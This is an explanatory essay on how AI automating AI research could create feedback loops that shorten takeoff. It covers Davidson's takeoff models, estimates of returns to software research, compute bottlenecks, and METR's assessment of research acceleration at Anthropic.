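# The feedback loop from automating AI research, and how far it could compress AI takeoff

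## How could AI that does AI research shorten the path to superhuman AI?

AI research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, so each one can help build a successor that is better at this work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Some think it could compress years of progress into months, which they call an intelligence explosion. Others expect each round of improvement to yield less than the one before, or expect a shortage of computer chips to hold back progress.

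### From Good's argument to the modern one

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

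*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Improvements may get harder to find. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even if the redesigns never stop, the machine never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. To conclude that an explosion would follow, Good needed a premise about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes.

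The modern version of the argument tries to supply this by counting research labour. The fullest account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It estimates that if AI could do research as well as an expert, at running costs like today's, the chips one leading developer already owns could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The AI researchers would look for ways to get more out of the same chips, and each gain would let the chips run more or better researchers, who would look for further gains.

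Chan and colleagues also list factors that could slow the feedback loop. Easy ideas run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Experiments use up computing power, and training uses up data. Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed.

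Takeoff is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. AI's capabilities and its effects on the world may advance at different speeds, since regulators or cautious managers can keep a capable system out of use for years. Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of much of what follows, therefore separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" in the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, and trusts his forecasts more for capabilities. He cares about speed because a faster takeoff is shorter, which leaves less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

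### Effective compute

Researchers often measure AI progress by the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power the software needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The computing power needed to match it on its basic training measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of improvement in AI software as a whole are higher, from about 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

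Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company with twice the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Better algorithms and more chips aren't quite interchangeable, although the formula treats them as if they were. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic gains help mainly in very large training runs, so they might help less if the supply of chips stopped growing.

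### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this unit to build an early quantitative model of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily take over all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

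The time from the 20% system to the 100% system is the gap in effective compute needed to train them, divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system needs 10,000 times more, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He based this on rough comparisons. GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which gives about five orders of magnitude. The correlation between human brain size and IQ, extrapolated far beyond the data, suggests about two. He considered anything from one to eight plausible. Davidson acknowledges that this is thin evidence for such an important number.

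The speed comes from better algorithms, cheaper computing power and bigger budgets for the largest training run. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Davidson's, suppose more and better chips raise effective compute threefold a year, and better algorithms do the same. Together they raise it ninefold a year, which would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 4.2 years. If AI then makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, algorithms contribute a 27-fold gain each year instead of threefold. The total becomes 81-fold a year, and the crossing takes about 2.1 years. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress only halves the time because the contribution from chips still grows at the old rate. With algorithmic progress ten times as fast, the crossing would take about nine months.

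Davidson's own calculation goes through several stages:

- With human effort alone, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. It slows to about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer claim a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, four orders of magnitude take eight years.
- A fuller simulation of human investment, with extra bottlenecks, stretches this to about 12 years.
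- When the simulation also lets AI do part of the research, the time falls to about five years.
- Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median was 2.9 years, the source of the headline figure of three.

The feedback loop enters at the step from 12 years to five. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, the human researchers can move to the other half, which then gets twice the attention, so progress at least doubles. AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, but the benefit is limited because the remaining human tasks still limit overall progress. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the extra work can add at most another factor of four. In general, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks therefore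 multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the average job. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might be doing 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research and speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. AI speeds up chip research in the same way. Faster progress in both raises effective compute, which lets AI take on more tasks, so the speed-up grows. Rising investment also contributes, since investors in the simulation "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks, and spending then climbs steeply.

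Davidson did include limits on how much AI could speed up research. A fixed share of the work in chip research needs laboratories and machinery, and he guessed that even unlimited AI researchers could speed up that research only about 100-fold without more equipment. In software research, the corresponding limit is computing power for experiments.

The drop from five years to three has less to do with feedback. The random runs often drew a low compute requirement for full automation, which rules out a wide gap. This reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Accounting for the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortened the median by roughly another year.

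The runs varied widely around the median. A tenth finished within 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5 years according to Davidson's results table, or 11 according to his summary. His personal forecast kept the three-year median but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thought AI progress might jump suddenly, and that ordinary delays in gathering data and putting systems to use would more often slow things down.

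### What moves the result

Davidson ranked the inputs by how much each one changes the length of takeoff. The most important is the total computing power needed for full automation. His median was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. When he lowered it to about 10³¹, the typical takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If full automation is that close, the gap cannot be very wide, and a company can cross much of it just by buying a larger share of the world's chips. The size of the gap ranks second, followed by the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much earlier AI research is automated than other work.

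Some of these inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training very capable AI double in efficiency every two and a half years, or improve about 1.3-fold a year. He called this conservative in 2023, and the newer estimates are several times faster. The median run also reached full automation only in 2043. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The comparison is loose because this figure covers one company's work rather than the whole economy, but it suggests lower requirements than Davidson's median, which in his model mean a faster takeoff.

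A more serious problem is in the model's structure, so better inputs would not fix it. Davidson estimated the compute needed for 20% automation and for 100%. The simulation also needs values for 5%, 10% and 50%, and its code fills them in with a fixed rule that widens the spacing below 20% whenever the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements widens. Suppose someone learns that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than they had thought, but learns nothing new about the easy ones. Entering this in the model lowers the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, and the simulated investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. Rewriting the code to keep the requirements for easy tasks unchanged lengthens takeoff in this scenario from 8.6 years to 11.

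Davidson replies that if tasks sit close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it too, so it makes sense for the two spacings to move together. That is a reasonable guess, but a user who changes one number in the model adopts this assumption without seeing it.

The same goes for one of the model's best-known results, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner because weaker systems have longer to help. This holds when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In reality, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate, such as a lack of good training data, might also make weaker systems less useful as researchers, in which case a slower takeoff would also come later. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter and in which direction they shift the result. Its three-year figure is only as reliable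 as its assumptions about how AI progress works, which nobody has been able to check against an actual takeoff.

### The loops that run through chips

Davidson's 2023 simulation combines software and hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate them into three feedback loops. In the software loop, better AI improves AI software, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, better AI designs better chips, which companies use to train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips. The table gives the three researchers' estimates, which they call very rough.

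| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model, less for smaller upgrades | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 |
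| Chip production | Building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

The hardware loops are slower to start, partly because AI will probably learn the work later. AI companies can record everything their own researchers do and train on it, but much of the know-how in chip-making passes from master to apprentice at other firms. Chip experiments also happen in the physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI quick feedback on its attempts. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has lagged behind other areas of AI.

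The other reason is the delay in the loop itself. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip design has little effect until factories have made many copies. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes around 12 months to print as many AI chips as already exist. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round a loop its generation time. If the generation time stays at a year, progress can be very fast, but it can't grow towards infinity within a finite time, however large the gain from each trip. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, and factories that take years to build are far from meeting that condition.

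AI already does a little of the work in the chip technology loop. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write programs, test them and improve the best ones. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Engineers checked the change, and Google adopted it in the design of an upcoming generation of its AI chips. The saving was small, and Google noted that its ordinary design software had also found it at a later stage. The change is a complete example of the first half of the loop, in which AI improves a chip's design. The second half, in which the new chips train a better model, can't start until the chips are manufactured.

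Despite these delays, the hardware loops could still matter, mostly because they are less likely to stall than the software loop. Historically, each doubling of research effort on computer hardware has led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories as long as raw materials last, and improvements in the robots would increase output further. The software loop depends on new ideas for using a fixed stock of chips, and whether it can keep accelerating on its own is an open question.

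Software has the most room to grow in the last column of the table, which seems to suggest the opposite, but much of that figure is conjecture. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will use 100,000 times more computation in training than a person uses in a lifetime of learning, and that software could improve another seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain. In any case, the gains from the loops add up. Software and chip technology together have room for about 18 orders of magnitude of improvement, and all three loops together have room for about 23 with the energy available on Earth. More chips also help software improve, because they allow larger experiments and make it practical to use methods that previously needed too much computation.

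Davidson and colleagues describe a plausible scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude before progress slows. They estimate that this is the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further acceleration would have to wait for chip research and factories. This takeoff would come in bursts, separated by a pause that might last years. In a faster version, the software burst produces AI good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, so there is hardly any pause.

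### How economic growth feeds the loops

Cunningham and colleagues also include a set of economic loops in their model. More capable AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. Output can mean one company's revenue or a country's GDP.

They work out when the loops together produce an acceleration that sustains itself. Each link in a loop has a strength, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The condition has three parts: the software loop, the money AI earns that companies spend on training compute and data, and the money they spend on computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. If the three add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any outside push. This can happen even when the software loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself. With invented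 numbers, if the software loop contributes 0.7 and the two economic channels contribute 0.2 each, the sum is 1.1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that when the software feedback loop is already strong, a small contribution from chips and the wider economy could be enough to make growth explosive. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automated software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, and Ord, who discusses models of this kind, expects some limit to take over well before that point.

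So far the economic loop is much easier to see inside AI companies than in the wider economy. The companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and they buy more chips as they grow, although most of what they spend still comes from investors. For the wider economy, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop also depends on building data centres and connecting them to power, which local politics can prevent. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects.

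## Would software progress keep accelerating, or run into diminishing returns?

The main reason to doubt that the software loop would keep accelerating is that researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found this pattern across the economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, steady progress has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

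AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. These discoveries can't be made again, even if AI takes over the research. Full automation therefore doesn't imply an explosion. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, progress slows down even without human bottlenecks.

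Better AI software can also enlarge the research workforce, which most research doesn't do. A better variety of wheat, for example, doesn't increase the number of plant breeders. Software progress could therefore keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, which is called a software intelligence explosion. This depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

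### Harder problems against a growing workforce

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the workforce in the example becomes infinite after eight months. If the number exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

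The number r measures the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work anyone has ever done on the problem. "Software" includes capabilities as well as efficiency. Eth and Davidson count an improvement as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI would.

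The underlying equation comes from the economics of growth:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is its rate of improvement, R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so that doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β is above zero, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

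Once AI supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R and dividing by S shows that the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r equals λ/β, the threshold is r = 1. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases but takes different values.

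If λ = 1 and r = 1.4, each doubling of software needs about 1.64 times as much work as the one before (2 to the power 1/1.4). Twice as many AI researchers share this work, so it takes 82% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about 4.9 and 4.0 months. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the one before and takes 35% longer, so the next two take about 8.1 and 10.9 months.

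Physical limits prevent the series for r = 1.4 from continuing forever and fitting infinitely many doublings into less than three years. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, and signals take time to cross the hardware. As software approaches these limits, r must fall towards zero, and progress starts to slow once r drops below 1. An explosion could still be very large if the limits are far away.

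Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which full automation shortens the first doubling to one month. With r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They think this is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined, and the improvement would start from AI that was already very capable.

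### What past progress suggests

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The best-studied case is image recognition. Training efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at about 1.4. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later estimated r for image recognition and language models. The ranges in the table come from different statistical methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

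| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
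| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but several ranges extend below it. The range for language models, the most relevant case, lies just above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This is a long extrapolation, because the estimates come from a period when people did the research.

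Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is around 1 to 4, higher than most estimates in the table. They argue that the efficiency data miss two kinds of progress, each of which might raise r by up to a factor of two. First, developers improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or connecting them to tools. Second, software progress gives AI new abilities, which may matter more than doing old tasks with less compute.

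The estimates may also be too high. Researchers had more computing power every year in the period studied, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers may have come from extra chips. Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, since it ignores changes in researchers' ability.

Another difficulty is that most of the AI estimates concern the compute needed to train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run them. Training and running efficiency have sometimes improved at similar rates. OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Eth and Davidson therefore treat an r above 1 for training as a rough sign that an explosion is likely, though not as proof.

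### How much progress could fit into a year

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after AI replaces every researcher at one company. Thirty AI systems replace each human and think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company's computing power stays the same, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

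Software progress would speed up by much less than 900-fold, because of duplicated work and limited computing power for experiments. Five AI researchers interviewed about this scenario estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by between twofold and 20-fold, with an average of fivefold. If software has driven half of recent progress, that average implies a speed-up of about tenfold for software. Several other methods gave 15-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of twofold to 32-fold, with a median of eightfold, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

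For r, they start with 1.4 from image recognition and adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows developers to train more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3, because a fixed stock of chips limits the growth in experiments.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up easy discoveries that become possible only on larger hardware.
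- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen by 2030 as software moves closer to its limits.

All five steps involve judgement, and the first has the largest effect. For that step, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Without it, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. To reflect the uncertainty, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that it starts above 1.

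They also need to know how far software could improve, and they guess that it could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. The reasoning is the same as for the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for the software loop. Matching the efficiency of human learning would give about four orders of magnitude, give or take two, and going beyond it would give another four to ten, because human learning is far from ideal. For instance, AI researchers spend most of their lives learning other things, and copies of an AI could share knowledge more directly than people can through speech.

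These gains are far larger than any on record. Even the 700-fold fall in the computing power needed to match GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of the limits involves a lot of guesswork.

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year. In 18%, they produce at least ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" means the recent yearly advance from software and chips combined, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. In 41% of simulations, the three years of progress fit into four months. Accounting for the time needed to train new models from scratch changes these figures by no more than two percentage points, because Davidson and Houlden assume that companies would use some of their efficiency gains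 to shorten training runs.

With every input at its median, however, most of this gain comes from the sudden increase in research labour and very little from continued acceleration. The initial eightfold speed-up cuts software's doubling time from three months to about 11 days. According to Davidson and Houlden's formula, the doubling time then shrinks by less than a sixth in total and starts to lengthen again after fewer than ten doublings. The feedback loop mainly stops the speed-up from fading quickly. The more dramatic results need r to stay well above 1 and the limits of software to be very far away.

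Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the specific numbers. The model assumes that AI improves smoothly, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI might discover a radical new method, or that current methods might stop working soon after full automation. It also starts at full automation, although AI would already have been speeding up the research for some time. They tried a version with a gradual build-up and reached the same broad conclusion.

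### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are not interchangeable

Putting all software progress into a single number treats a more capable AI as equivalent to some larger number of weaker ones. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over, which includes doing the same task better. Each has its own return, similar to r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

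Suppose AI keeps getting cheaper to run but never learns to do the last tenth of research tasks. As in Davidson's 2023 model, the tasks left to humans then limit overall progress. On Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to only about 370 times what the human researchers would achieve alone. Because this limit is fixed and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows unless AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

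If AI learns to do more and more tasks but needs just as much compute to run, the chips can supply only a fixed amount of AI labour, and each newly automated task takes some of that labour away from the others. The AI workforce doesn't grow, so progress gradually slows as new ideas get harder to find. Fast improvement in either the range of tasks AI can do or the efficiency with which it runs can't make up for improvement in the other being too slow.

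Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks that AI has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. He also estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

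That conclusion relies on few long tasks, since only 15 in his main sample took people more than four hours. When he also includes tasks of one to four hours in the fit, each doubling automates much less of the remaining work, and this change alone would lower the return to about 1.4. His simulations, which vary all the inputs, have a median of 2.01.

The return for efficiency is much closer to the threshold of 1, at 1.07 with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. A slightly lower estimate of efficiency growth would put the return below 1.

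Tadepalli gets the efficiency figure by averaging four estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten. Three of them, based on the cost of running language models, of training them and of training image-recognition systems, are fairly close together. The fourth, which counts only the gains that don't depend on the scale of training, is an improvement of just 2.6-fold over 11 years. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency return to about 1.26. But it may deserve more weight, because an explosion on a fixed stock of chips could not rely on ever-larger training runs.

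Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, AI takes over tasks fast enough but efficiency improves too slowly. In 7%, efficiency improves fast enough but AI takes over tasks too slowly, and in the remaining 7%, both are too slow. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to reflect weak and conflicting evidence. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

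His model also leaves out full automation, the case that Davidson and Houlden start from, because some tasks always remain for humans. It doesn't include the computing power that experiments need either. If AI did take over every task, the human bottleneck would disappear, and the efficiency return would decide the outcome in the simpler model with a single r. That return is above 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, close to Davidson and Houlden's figure of about 60% for r. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations draw on Epoch AI's work on image recognition and use wide ranges centred just above 1.

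## How much has AI sped up AI research so far, and does computing power limit it?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company with millions of automated researchers and no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test, so its progress would depend on how many experiments its chips could run. This is the compute-bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion. The usual reply is that extra labour can save computing power, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, pick the most promising ones and try them on a small scale first.

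### Can labour replace computing power?

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough extra labour can raise research output without limit on a fixed stock of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits output however much labour is added. When σ is zero, output rises only if both increase.

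Suppose labour and computing power count equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the software loop could lead to an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simplest model. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 2 when labour and computing power count equally. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

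The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that computing power and labor are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that the cost of one experiment at that scale has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When they count experiments instead of calculations, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and frontier-scale experiments look like near-perfect complements.

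The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption also keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much computing power in 2024 as its final training runs.

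Even if researchers need to know how an idea performs at frontier scale, they can sometimes predict the result of a large run from a small one. Whitfill and Wu assume this skill stays constant. If AI became better at it than people are, the same chips would support more useful experiments.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, which would hold back algorithms that help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026) calls these algorithms scale-dependent in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and illustrates them with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

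Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would not improve AI at all until companies had the computing power to exploit them. But the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies that expected bigger training runs every year had good reason to seek algorithms that work best in bigger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other kinds.

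Davidson thinks scale-dependence weakens the case for an explosion only slightly. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in scale should add little to the measured gains. This guess matters a good deal because he and Houlden earlier cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 for a related reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

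The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

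METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

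Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum scores.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models themselves.

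METR guesses AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

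METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. But he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies also use chips for experiments, and they can rely heavily on those even when they make progress without much larger training runs.

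Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the analysis behind that finding, and they have to trust METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up.

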